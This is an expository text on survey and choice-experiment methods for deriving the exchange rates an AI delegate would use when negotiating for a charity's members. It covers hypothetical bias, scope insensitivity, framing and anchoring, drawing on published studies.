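In *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, Fitzgerald (2026) points out that most tests compare average answers, while many researchers want to know how much an answer changes when one feature changes. Suppose members say they would pay $20 for a plan that only vaccinates children, and do pay $20. Adding some forest to the plan raises what they say to $26 but what they pay to only $22. A test using the first plan would find no bias, although the survey answers value the forest at $6, three times the $2 members actually pay for it. When Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that had varied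 both the stakes and some other feature, the bias in average answers and the bias in the feature's effect sometimes had opposite signs.

An exchange rate depends on the effects of features, so the most relevant tests directly compare these effects between stated and incentivized choices. Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler (2025) made this comparison with more than 2,100 investors in Germany and France in *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ between stated and incentivized choice experiments?*. The investors' WTP for sustainability was not significantly higher when their choices had no financial consequences. This is encouraging for choice experiments, but investors regularly make decisions of this kind, so the result may not extend to goods that few people have ever bought, such as a hectare of forest.

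### Why the form of the question matters

Carson and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that economists should distinguish surveys that respondents think will change nothing from those they think might have an effect. If the answers change nothing, every answer serves respondents equally well, so economic theory doesn't predict which one they will give. A survey is consequential if respondents believe that their answers may affect both what is done and what they pay. They then have a reason to prefer one answer, though it may not be the truthful one.

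A question is incentive compatible if telling the truth is the respondent's best strategy. Johnston and colleagues stress that consequentiality is necessary for incentive compatibility but not sufficient. According to Whitehead and colleagues, a single yes-or-no vote is incentive compatible if the survey is consequential and everyone would have to pay.

Suppose a programme would provide one more cheap flat, which the woman values at $60, at a cost to her of $40, and her yes would raise the chance of its going ahead by some small amount q. Voting yes is worth q × ($60 − $40) to her, which is positive however small q is. If the cost were $80, a yes would be worth q × ($60 − $80), which is negative, so she should vote no. Voting honestly is therefore best for her whatever the programme costs her. But if q is one in a thousand, voting the wrong way in either case loses her only two cents on average,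 so the theory doesn't guarantee that she will think hard about her vote.

Other formats can reward a false answer even when the survey is consequential:

- **An open-ended question.** If she expects to pay $40 whatever she says, she can help the programme by naming $1,000. If she expects her bill to rise with her answer, she should name less than $60.
- **A voluntary donation.** Saying yes may persuade a charity to start a project, after which she can leave the giving to others. Stated donations are then too high and actual donations too low, so the gap between them exaggerates the error in the survey.
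- **A new product.** Saying that she would buy it may persuade a firm to launch it, and she can decide later whether to buy.
- **A choice among several packages.** If only one can go ahead and her favourite has little support, she may do better to pick her second choice.
- **A series of choices.** She may reject a package that she would gladly accept at $20 because an earlier question offered something similar for $10.

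Many of the experiments in the meta-analyses involve donations or private goods, so their results are weak evidence about how people would respond in a consequential vote on a compulsory tax.

Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau tested the theory in *Truth in Consequentiality* (2012). They worked out conditions under which even a series of yes-or-no choices is incentive compatible. The main condition is that people treat each choice as if it were the only one. In a field experiment, they compared decisions that committed participants to pay with decisions that had no direct financial consequences. They concluded that people can answer truthfully without paying, provided they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy. Carson, Groves and List (2014) varied the probability that a vote would be binding. People who knew their vote might be binding voted much like those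 whose vote certainly would be, while those in a purely hypothetical vote said yes more often.

The second design is stronger in one respect, because researchers can assign people a probability but not a belief about whether a government will listen. People who like a programme may be more willing to believe it will happen, so respondents who consider a survey consequential may also differ from the rest in other ways.

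### Remedies

Researchers have tried to reduce hypothetical bias both by changing the survey and by adjusting the answers afterwards. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the mean ratio was 1.42 where researchers had used some remedy and 2.52 where they had not. Crane (2018), in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, reports the reductions that Penn and Hu estimated for three common techniques. Applied to a stated value of $20 and a real one of $10, they would have these effects:

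| Remedy | Reduction in the gap | Stated value after the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty script ("cheap talk") | 41% | $15.90 |
| Stressing consequences | 95% | $10.50 |
| Certainty follow-up | 99% | $10.10 |

These are averages across different studies, and individual experiments are less consistent.

An honesty script tells respondents that people often overstate what they would pay in surveys and asks them not to. Scripts range from about 20 words to nearly 400. A script may simply push answers down, so someone who would have answered accurately might understate their value. A researcher without real payments for comparison would not notice.

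In a certainty follow-up, people who have voted yes say how sure they are, often on a scale from 0 to 10, and researchers count unsure yes votes as no. Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would pay $20, but only 35 of them rate their certainty at 7 or more, and 15 at 9 or more. If 35 people would really pay, a cut-off of 7 gives the right count, but a cut-off of 9 misses more than half of them. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found that the method works better than honesty scripts and can remove the bias completely, but can also overcorrect. The right cut-off may differ between surveys, and finding it requires data on real payments, which most surveys lack.

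Certainty adjustments can also change exchange rates. If the charity's members are equally willing to pay for forest and vaccination but less sure about forest, the adjustment will remove more of the yes votes for forest than for vaccination. A delegate would then treat the members' uncertainty about forest as a sign that they care less about it.

There is less evidence on oaths and other appeals to honesty. Only four of the observations Atozou and colleagues collected used an honesty prompt, compared with 79 that used a "cheap talk" honesty script. In *Preference elicitation under oath* (2013), Nicolas Jacquemet and co-workers asked bidders to swear to answer honestly before an auction. When people bid for dolphin protection, the oath lowered the highest bids but also turned some zero bids into positive ones. This suggests an oath may do more than make people cautious.

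Telling people that their answers matter can backfire. In a survey on protecting monarch butterflies, Penn (2017) found that saying this beforehand may have increased the bias. It worked better to ask people afterwards whether they believed their answers mattered, and to use their replies in the analysis. This fits Carson and Groves's argument, since the message affects answers only if it changes what people believe, and believing it may give them a reason to exaggerate if the payment is voluntary.

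Haghani and colleagues recommend that every choice experiment use at least one remedy for hypothetical bias. Where people also make real choices, *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) proposes estimating preferences from those choices and the experiment together. The real choices help correct hypothetical bias, and the experiment adds random variation in the options' features, which market data lack.

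### When the answers instruct a negotiator

A person instructing an AI delegate knows that her answers will count, so she has good reason to think about them. This should weaken hypothetical bias, but she also has a motive to exaggerate how bad a concession would be for her.

Suppose the woman beside the wooded plot faces a larger development with 20 extra cheap flats at stake. Her true limit is giving up three trees per flat. To make a profit, the developer needs to fell at least 2 or at least 2.4 trees per flat, and the woman considers these two minimums equally likely. Her delegate settles halfway between her stated limit and the developer's minimum, or walks away if no deal satisfies both. The table shows what happens if she states her true limit or claims it is 2.2.

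| Developer's minimum per flat | She states 3 | She states 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trees | 50 trees felled; she gains 10 | 42 trees felled; she gains 18 |
| 2.4 trees | 54 trees felled; she gains 6 | No deal; she gains 0 |
| Her average gain | 8 | 9 |

Her gain is the 60 trees she was willing to give up for the flats, minus the trees she loses. Exaggerating raises her average gain from eight trees to nine, even though it prevents a worthwhile deal half the time. The developer's average gain, measured the same way, falls from eight trees to one.

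She has this incentive because the delegate mechanically turns her limit into the terms of the deal. If it instead kept her true limit private and chose its bargaining position to serve her, she would have no reason to mislead it, because it could make any helpful bluff itself. An exaggerated asking price could still lose both sides the deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when each side's limit is private and a worthwhile deal may or may not exist, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can secure every worthwhile deal.

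The delegate could also bring her a final offer, such as 50 trees for 20 flats, and ask for a yes or no. Answering honestly is best for her if she believes the offer is final. If she thinks a refusal will send the delegate back for better terms, she may turn down a deal she would be happy with.

In a group, members can also exaggerate to outweigh one another. Suppose five members of the charity would give up 100, 200, 250, 300 and 400 hectares of forest to vaccinate 100 more children, and the delegate uses the mean, 250, as the group's rate. The member who would give up 400 can raise the mean to 400 by claiming 1,150. If the delegate uses the median, the same claim leaves the group's rate at 250. A member who wants the group's rate to be as close as possible to her own then gains nothing by misstating it. The drawback, as in the Alaska survey, is that the median gives no extra weight to strong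 feelings.

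## Testing whether answers respond to quantity

Even honest answers can give a misleading exchange rate if people give little thought to how much of each thing is on offer. Researchers call it scope insensitivity when stated values barely change despite a large change in quantity. To test for it, they usually describe a small programme to one group and a large one to another, then compare what the two groups say they would pay.

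### The bird study

The best-known test is one of the studies Exxon sponsored. William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta malls how much they would pay to stop birds from dying in oil ponds in the Rocky Mountain states. The shoppers filled in the questionnaire themselves, and each read about only one programme, which would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) reports that the median answer was $25 in all three groups and that the means hardly differed. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the same people would pay $8 to vaccinate one child.

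| Birds saved | Mean stated value | Value per bird | Birds worth one vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents | 200 |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.39 cents | 2,050 |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.044 cents | 18,200 |

The value per bird falls about ninetyfold from the first row to the last, so the exchange rate between birds and vaccinations depends almost entirely on the number of birds chosen for the questionnaire.

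Dividing the total by the number of birds gives an average value per bird, but a delegate needs to know what a few more or fewer birds are worth. Increasing the number of birds from 2,000 to 200,000 raised the mean answer by only $8. Taken literally, this result implies that people would give up the additional 198,000 birds to vaccinate one child.

The problem is worse if people ignore both quantities, because the survey designer then unintentionally sets the exchange rate by choosing the quantities. Suppose the charity's members would pay $50 for any forest plan and $50 for any vaccination plan. If the survey offers 500 hectares of forest and vaccinations for 100 children, their answers imply that vaccinating one child is worth five hectares. If it offers 5,000 hectares instead, the same answers imply that vaccinating one child is worth 50 hectares.

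### Why stated values may barely change

Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued in 1992 that people answering these surveys are buying moral satisfaction, the "warm glow" that Diamond and Hausman also described. People may get as much of that feeling from saving 2,000 birds as from saving 200,000.

Kahneman and Knetsch ran a short telephone survey. One group said they would pay $136 on average for better environmental services. They allocated $29 of this to disaster preparedness, including $14 for rescue equipment and staff. Another group, asked only about rescue equipment and staff, said they would pay $123. People valued the same good much less as part of a larger package than on its own, an effect Kahneman and Knetsch called embedding.

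Carson replies that economic theory predicts some embedding, because people who have already paid for the rest of a package have less money left and may have less need for one more part of it. He also doubts that anyone hearing "environmental services" would think of rescue equipment. Many economists consider moral satisfaction irrelevant as a motive, as long as the person would really pay. That may justify using the $80 in a cost-benefit analysis of one programme, but it doesn't help a delegate, because if the payment buys a good feeling that saving 2,000 birds already provides, saving the other 198,000 has almost no value to the person paying.

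A related explanation is that people judge an image instead of a number. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, cites Kahneman and two co-authors, who argue that people picture a typical example of what they are valuing, whatever its quantity. Someone who pictures a single oil-soaked bird may give the same answer for any number of birds.

People may also consider the quantity and still give similar answers for different amounts. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) lists 13 explanations from earlier research. The simplest is that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. In one survey on giant pandas, people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of habitat, but almost nothing for another hectare once there were 200.

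People may also doubt that a large programme will work. Someone who would pay $100 for a small forest and $200 for one twice the size will offer the same amount for both if they think the larger plan is half as likely to succeed. In a Kentucky survey, people valued preserving all of the state's horse farms less than preserving 75 per cent of them, probably because they found the full plan implausible.

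Finally, the description may be unclear. The bird questionnaire also described the three quantities as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. A shopper who looked at the percentages instead of the counts would have seen three small numbers. People may also reject the researcher's distinction. If a plan buys a habitat that shelters five endangered species, they may reasonably assume that it protects all five, even if the questionnaire mentions only two.

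The right exchange rate depends on which explanation is correct. If people who have saved 20,000 birds care little about saving more, the flat answers are accurate, and a delegate should give up very little for extra birds. If they doubted or misread the larger programme, the same answers understate how much they value the birds. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using only the stated values, so they have to ask people what they thought they were paying for.

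### Studies that pass the test

Carson considers the bird study a poor test. Shoppers surveyed in a mall have little reason to concentrate, the sample contained many young people, and respondents' characteristics explained little of the variation in their answers. A few very large answers also distorted the means. After trimming the extremes, he found a statistically significant relationship between the share of birds saved and the stated value. But even the trimmed means did not rise steadily, and he concedes that the study is probably evidence of scope insensitivity if one trusts a quick mall survey.

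Other data collected by the critics are more favourable to surveys. David Schkade and John Payne, also with Exxon's support, gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The mean answers, from the fewest birds to the most, were $84, $62 and $122. Without the two largest answers, the means were $54, $62 and $88, which at least rise with the number of birds. In another Exxon-sponsored study, people said they would pay $29 to protect one wilderness area and $79 to protect 57 areas with about ten times as much land.

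Carson also listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups placed significantly different values on larger and smaller goods. Passive-use value was thought to be important in 19 of them. The list disproves the claim that people always ignore quantity, but it does not show how often they do, because Carson was collecting studies that found a difference. It includes several of his own studies and his reanalyses of Exxon-sponsored data.

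Critics who also counted failures found a less favourable record. According to Chung, James Burrows and colleagues found in 2017 that 27 of 59 studies of passive-use values, including seven of the 11 studies of forests, failed a test with separate groups. In 2012, Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train counted little more than a third of studies as clear passes.

These counts depend on what researchers chose to publish. In *They doth protest too much, methinks*, Whitehead (2024) describes how one of his papers came to count as a pass. The version he submitted included some analyses in which quantity had a significant effect and others in which it did not. A referee called this nonsense, the editor agreed, and the published paper contained only an analysis that passed. Another of his papers kept the full range of results, and the critics classified it as mixed.

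Researchers are much more likely to find that answers respond to quantity when they ask the same person about several quantities. Critics reply that people who have just valued a small programme will name a higher figure for a larger one simply to be consistent. Carson counters with a survey about raising the water level of Mono Lake in California. People valued the first two rises highly but the third much less, because it would topple many of the lake's famous limestone towers and displace some species. Their answers therefore reflected more than a wish to be consistent. A delegate acting for one person needs to ask that person about several quantities, because comparing separate groups shows only how a population responds.

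The largest test with separate groups followed the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a BP drilling platform in the Gulf of Mexico. *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017) describes the study, which Richard Bishop, Carson and others carried out for the government bodies responsible for the Gulf's natural resources. Interviewers visited 3,656 randomly selected adults and asked them to vote on a one-time tax to prevent a similar spill. Some read about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The others read about the same injuries plus harm to bottlenose dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

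The average household would pay at least $153 to prevent the larger set, which comes to $17.2 billion for about 112 million households. Of the three earlier oil-spill studies Lopes and Kipperberg knew of that had compared separate groups, only this one passed the test. Its result shows that a careful survey can detect a difference even when most of the value is passive-use value. But the larger set added new kinds of harm rather than more of the same kind, so we can't tell from this result how much more people would pay to save twice as many birds.

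### Measuring the response

A significance test shows only whether stated value changed with quantity, and a large enough sample can detect a trivial change. Scope elasticity measures the size of the response, as the percentage change in stated value for a one per cent change in quantity. An elasticity of zero means that quantity makes no difference, while an elasticity of one means that doubling the quantity doubles the value.

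For two quantities, researchers usually divide each change by the average of its two end points:

elasticity = (change in value / average value) ÷ (change in quantity / average quantity)

Lopes and Kipperberg used this formula in a survey about preventing oil spills in Lofoten, a group of islands in Arctic Norway. In 2013, 1,400 Norwegians voted on an annual tax to prevent one of four spills. On average, households would pay 1,086 Norwegian kroner (NOK) to prevent the smallest spill, which would soil 5 kilometres of coast, and NOK 1,869 to prevent the largest, which would soil 400 kilometres. The two amounts differ by NOK 783, which is 53 per cent of their average, NOK 1,477.5. The two lengths of coast differ by 395 kilometres, which is 195 per cent of their average, 202.5 kilometres. Dividing 53 by 195 gives an elasticity of 0.27.

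This formula is misleading when the quantities are very far apart, because it cannot show a change above 200 per cent. If the elasticity were 0.27 throughout, soiling 80 times as much coast would make the value 3.3 times as large, but it was only 1.7 times as large. Dividing the logarithm of 1.7 by the logarithm of 80 avoids the problem and gives an elasticity of 0.12. For the bird study, the usual formula gives 0.05 and the logarithmic one 0.02.

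The elasticity also shows how to get from an average value to the value of one more unit:

value of one more unit = elasticity × (total value / quantity)

If the charity's members would pay $20 to protect 1,000 hectares and the elasticity at that point is 0.25, the average value is two cents per hectare, but one more hectare is worth half a cent. If both goods have the same elasticity, it cancels out of the exchange rate between them. If the elasticity is 0.25 for forest and 0.75 for vaccination, an exchange rate based on averages overstates forest's value relative to vaccination by a factor of three.

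### How much response is enough

The Arrow-Solow panel wanted stated values to respond adequately to the amount of damage. It later said that "plausible" would have been a better word, but neither word specifies how large the response should be.

The most lenient standard is an elasticity above zero. Eric Amiran and Daniel Hagen showed in 2010 that a person with perfectly consistent preferences can have an elasticity as close to zero as you like, so a low figure does not prove that the answers are wrong. But even the bird study might meet this standard with a large enough sample.

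Burrows and colleagues suggested minimum elasticities of 0.2 or 0.5. Doubling the quantity raises the value by about 15 per cent at an elasticity of 0.2 and about 41 per cent at 0.5. Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021), in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, object that the 0.2 threshold has no clear basis in theory or evidence. Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, proposed judging each elasticity by whether it is plausible for the good in question. He also simulated elasticities for two assumed relationships between quantity and value. When the relationship was curved, 95 per cent of the simulated elasticities fell between about 0.18 and 0.97, a range so wide that few surveys would fall outside it.

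A fixed threshold is also hard to apply because the elasticity depends on the analysis. In the Lofoten survey, it was 0.27 between the smallest and largest spills, but the average over all six pairs of spills was 0.18. An estimation method that assumed no particular curve lowered the figure for the smallest and largest spills to 0.08. Lopes and Kipperberg had also excluded about a quarter of respondents because of the reasons those respondents gave for their votes, and including them lowered the elasticities.

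The weak response in Lofoten seems to be due in large part to people considering the larger spills less likely, even though the questionnaire said that a spill was certain within ten years unless the government acted. The last column shows Lopes and Kipperberg's estimates of what people would have paid if they had considered all four spills equally likely.

| Spill | Average perceived chance | Stated value (NOK a year) | Value with equal chances (NOK a year) |
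|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 54% | 1,086 | 1,020 |
| Medium | 43% | 1,418 | 1,225 |
| Large | 33% | 1,639 | 2,015 |
| Very large | 27% | 1,869 | 2,394 |

The adjustment raised the elasticity between the smallest and largest spills from 0.27 to 0.41, which is still a fairly weak response to 80 times as much soiled coast. Lopes and Kipperberg suggest that Norwegians regard Lofoten as exceptional, so any serious spill would spoil it and the spill's size would matter less. A delegate who accepted that explanation would give up a lot to prevent a first spill but little to limit the size of one.

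Desvousges, Mathews and Train prefer a stricter check, the adding-up test. Suppose a person would pay $30 to protect one forest and, having paid for it, another $10 to protect a second. They should then be willing to pay $40 for both together. The test allows the second forest to be worth less than the first, so falling marginal value can't explain a failure. Desvousges and co-workers used a survey funded by BP to value a whole programme and its four parts. They reported in 2015 that the values of the parts did not add up to the value of the whole.

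Whitehead objects that the data were too poor to support that conclusion. At some costs, more people voted yes than at a lower cost. When he estimated the value of the whole programme by another method, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from $234 to $2,062, which includes the parts' total of $1,114. Estimates this imprecise can't show that the values do add up either. He admits that his first critique contained a statistical mistake, but says correcting it did not change his conclusion. Whitehead is also connected to the dispute through his work as a consultant for Florida on its damage assessment after the BP spill. Carson adds that tests of how much a value should change depend on strong assumptions about people's preferences.

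Whoever is right about that survey, values that fail to add up could lead a delegate to give up too much in a negotiation. Suppose the charity's members value each of four forests at $30 when asked about it alone, but value all four together at only $50. If the landowner offers the forests one at a time, a delegate using the separate values could give up $120 worth of vaccinations for $50 worth of forest. The delegate should value each new forest based on what it has already secured.

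### Choice experiments and better descriptions

Choice experiments can hide scope insensitivity, because a linear model assumes that value rises in proportion to quantity (an elasticity of one), whatever people answer. Dugstad and colleagues examined ten environmental choice experiments and found that four used such a model throughout. Only three of the ten discussed sensitivity to quantity. Another four estimated a separate value for each level of an attribute. The elasticity was below one in three of these and above one in the fourth, which was about forest losses from climate change.

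In Dugstad and colleagues' own experiment on expanding renewable energy in Norway, the elasticities ranged from 0.13 to 0.58, depending on the attribute, the statistical model, where respondents lived and the unit used to describe wind power. An exchange rate from a straight-line model may therefore be reasonable near the middle of the tested levels but badly wrong near the ends.

If people struggle to picture large quantities, seeing them might help. Chung tested this with 246 people in London, most of them students. Half watched a nine-minute video about the Amazon rainforest. The others explored the same scenes in a virtual-reality headset, in a room heated to 32°C and scented like wet soil. Everyone saw satellite images illustrating two programmes, one protecting 20 per cent of the forest and the other 50 per cent, and said how much they would donate to each.

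The video group would give £6.27 on average for the smaller programme and £10.49 for the larger one, while the headset group would give £7.20 and £12.76. The elasticities were 0.576 and 0.588, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Chung concludes that video is good enough for most surveys and much cheaper. But no group read only a description, so the experiment can't show that either format improved on text. Each person also valued both programmes, so some may have given a higher figure for the larger one to be consistent.

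Chung also asked some participants for binding donations. These averaged about a fifth of what other participants said they would give, but varied with quantity almost as strongly. In the headset group, the elasticity was 0.584 for real donations and 0.616 for hypothetical ones. Hypothetical bias can therefore greatly inflate the amounts people state while barely changing how those amounts vary with quantity.

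### Testing a survey before using its rates

Before giving a delegate any exchange rates, the charity could ask three separate groups of members about protecting 200, 1,000 and 5,000 hectares respectively, with the rest of the questionnaire unchanged. Using three quantities instead of two can show where the value starts to level off. The questionnaire should give the number of hectares and show them on a map. Afterwards, it should ask members how much forest they thought the plan would protect and how likely it was to succeed. The charity should then run the same test for vaccinations.

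The groups need to be fairly large. For example, a survey needs about 390 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference if 50 per cent of one group vote for a plan and 60 per cent of the other vote for a larger plan at the same fee.

Suppose the average values for the three areas of forest are $10, $16 and $18. The second plan adds 800 hectares, worth $6, and the third adds another 4,000, worth only $2. At the earlier rate of $5 per 100 children, vaccinating 40 more children is worth $2. If the charity already protects 1,000 hectares, its delegate could give up about 270 of them to vaccinate those children. If it protects 5,000, the delegate could give up 4,000, so a single average rate would be wrong in both negotiations.

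If the value does not rise at all, the next step depends on the answers to the follow-up questions. Members who understood the larger plan and believed in it are probably saying that they don't need more forest, and the delegate can act on that. If they misunderstood or doubted the plan, the charity should rewrite the questionnaire and not calculate a rate until the new version passes the test.

The delegate should never apply a rate to quantities outside the range tested in the survey. These answers don't show what the last 200 hectares are worth, and members might refuse to give them up whatever they were offered. The answers also don't show whether 20,000 hectares would be worth more than 5,000. If a proposed deal would take either the forest or the number of children beyond the tested range, the delegate should ask the members before agreeing.

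## Testing whether wording and reference numbers move the answer

Suppose the charity has a plan that would save 400 hectares of a 1,000-hectare forest from loggers. Its questionnaire could describe the plan as protecting 400 hectares or as losing 600. The outcome is the same either way, so a member's exchange rate between forest and vaccination should not depend on which description she reads. If she would give up 250 hectares per 100 children after one description and 150 after the other, her delegate doesn't know which rate to use. If the delegate brings offers back to her, the other side could also reword them to get better terms.

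Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, uses the term "description invariance" for the requirement that preferences stay the same when the same options are described differently. Psychologists call a change in answers caused by the description a framing effect. When preferences change with the description, no single set of utilities can represent them, and choice experiments calculate exchange rates from utilities.

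### The disease problem

The best-known example is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. In this version, 400 people would die under the first programme, and the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain programme.

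Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life matters a little less than the one before. In a version they estimated in 1992, value grows with the quantity raised to the power 0.88. If we ignore the theory's adjustments to probabilities, the gamble is worth 88 per cent as much as saving 200 people for certain when the outcomes are described as lives saved, so the certain programme looks better. When they are described as deaths, the gamble is 95 per cent as bad as losing 400 people for certain, which makes it the more attractive option.

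The disease problem measures attitudes to risk, not an exchange rate between two values. But a delegate faces the same kind of choice when it can accept a firm offer or hold out for a better one. Members may tell it to accept if they hear the firm offer described as hectares saved, but to hold out if they hear it described as hectares lost.

Later studies confirmed the effect but found a smaller gap than the original 50 percentage points. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reports a meta-analysis of similar problems in which 63 per cent chose the certain gain and 41 per cent the certain loss, a gap of 22 points. *Online panels in social science research* reports a gap of 33 points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 27 among attentive members of another online panel. A large replication project found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, and a survey of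 more than 100,000 people from 49 countries found a similar one.

Framing also affects moral judgments, which are closer to the charity's questions. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations when separate groups read the two versions. They also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller.

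Some changes of wording matter much less. According to the same review of risky choices, messages that stress the benefits of acting are about as persuasive as messages that stress the disadvantages of not acting. In a meta-analysis of food labels, positive wording improved people's attitudes considerably but barely changed what they intended to do.

### Whether the two descriptions are equivalent

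The usual objection to the disease problem is that the two descriptions of the certain programme leave out different facts. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. The reader might likewise take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. Someone who reads the sentences this way has good reason to prefer the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

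*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested this with 1,697 American adults. Each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Some read the usual incomplete descriptions, and others read complete ones, such as "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved". A third set of descriptions was deliberately one-sided. One version mentioned only the people the certain option would save and the chance that the gamble would save nobody.

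| Descriptions | Chose the gamble, gains version | Chose the gamble, losses version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Complete | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |
| One-sided | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 points |

Complete descriptions removed more than half of the usual gap, but not all of it, which suggests that much of the gap came from missing information. Earlier studies, most of them much smaller, had usually found that complete descriptions removed the whole gap. DeKay suggests that "400 people will not be saved" seems less extreme than "no people will be saved", so the remaining gap may come from how strong the words sound.

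The charity should therefore state both how much forest a plan would protect and how much it would lose. The one-sided versions show how much a careless or biased questionnaire could change the result, even if every statement in it were true.

### Arbitrary numbers and orderly answers

A number that people see before they answer, called an anchor, can also pull their answer towards it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a price equal to the last two digits of their US social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

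The digits were unrelated to the products, but students with high digits offered much more. The table groups the students into fifths by their digits. The last column shows the average value of a cordless keyboard divided by that of a trackball, a device used in place of a mouse.

| Students' digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Trackballs worth one keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | 1.9 |
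| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | 2.3 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | 2.2 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | 1.6 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | 2.1 |

The dollar values more than tripled between the lowest and highest fifths, while the relative value of the products showed no clear trend. More than 95 per cent of students valued the keyboard above the trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because people value products sensibly relative to one another, but the overall level of those values is largely arbitrary.

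An anchor that raises both values by the same proportion doesn't change the exchange rate between them. But each student used the same digits for both products. If one group had priced trackballs after seeing high numbers and another had priced keyboards after seeing low ones, the averages in the table suggest values of about $26 and $16. A keyboard would then have seemed worth only 0.6 trackballs. The charity could get a similarly distorted exchange rate if it valued forest and vaccination in separate surveys with different cost ranges.

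Coherent arbitrariness also means that a consistency check can be misleading. In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant noise to 132 people and asked how much money they would need to hear it again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Some had first considered a hypothetical offer of 10 cents, and others an offer of 50 cents. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group asked for 60. Both groups asked for more to hear longer noises, in similar proportions, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds. Anyone who looked at only one group would have seen prices rise sensibly with duration and might have concluded that they reflected a settled dislike of the noise.

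Tests that ask the same person about several quantities can be misleading, because a person's second answer may be consistent with the first even if the first was little more than a guess. In 1998 Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to value small and large amounts of household goods such as toilet paper and tuna. The difference between the two values was 2.5 times as large when the same people valued both amounts as when separate groups each valued one.

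A reference number can change people's answers even when the trade-off doesn't involve money. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people to choose between hearing an unpleasant noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink. They first asked half of them a hypothetical question about one minute of noise and the other half about three minutes. Later, the first group would put up with 82 seconds of noise on average to avoid the drink, and the second group 162 seconds, so changing the duration in the earlier question almost doubled the amount of noise people would accept.

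### How strong anchoring is

Later studies mostly found weaker effects. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept. The average correlation between the anchor and the stated value was about 0.27, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the six products in the 2003 experiment. For openly random anchors it was 0.21, so the anchor accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in answers. Real payments had no clear effect on the strength of anchoring.

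The correlation rose to 0.42 when the anchor seemed relevant, such as a price another person had paid. This figure matters more for surveys, since respondents have no reason to think that the cost in a questionnaire is random. The strongest effect in the collection, a correlation above 0.8, came from a 1998 field study of an environmental good. Li and colleagues treat that result as an extreme outlier, and a typical survey is unlikely to show an effect that large. But the results varied far more than chance would explain, so the charity can't use the average to predict how strong anchoring will be in its own questionnaire.

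Defenders of surveys reply that the same anomalies occur in markets, and Johnston and colleagues note that economists still tend to accept market data at face value. This is a fair answer to critics who would use only market data, since the business students were making real purchases. But a delegate needs to know what its members want, and finding arbitrary prices in markets doesn't make arbitrary prices in surveys a better guide to that.

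### Anchors and labels inside a survey

In a double-bounded survey, the second cost depends on the answer to the first, so the first cost can act as an anchor. *Valuing an urban marathon as a public sport service* (2026) describes a Korean survey that used two versions to reduce this problem. One started at 2,000 won (about $1.40) and then offered 3,000 or 1,000, and the other started at 5,000 and then offered 6,000 or 4,000.

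Two versions like these also allow a simple check. Anyone who would pay 4,000 won would also pay 3,000, so the share accepting at least 4,000 in the second version should be no higher than the share accepting at least 3,000 in the first. If it is higher by more than chance would explain, the starting cost probably influenced the answers.

Other researchers assign the starting cost at random, as in *Implementing Carbon Capture and Storage in the United Kingdom* (2025), whose pilot survey started at £5, £10, £25, £50 or £100. Random assignment lets researchers measure the starting cost's effect but doesn't remove it. Those five amounts average £38, so if people's values moved a fifth of the way towards the starting cost they saw, people who would really pay £10 would answer on average as if they would pay £15.60.

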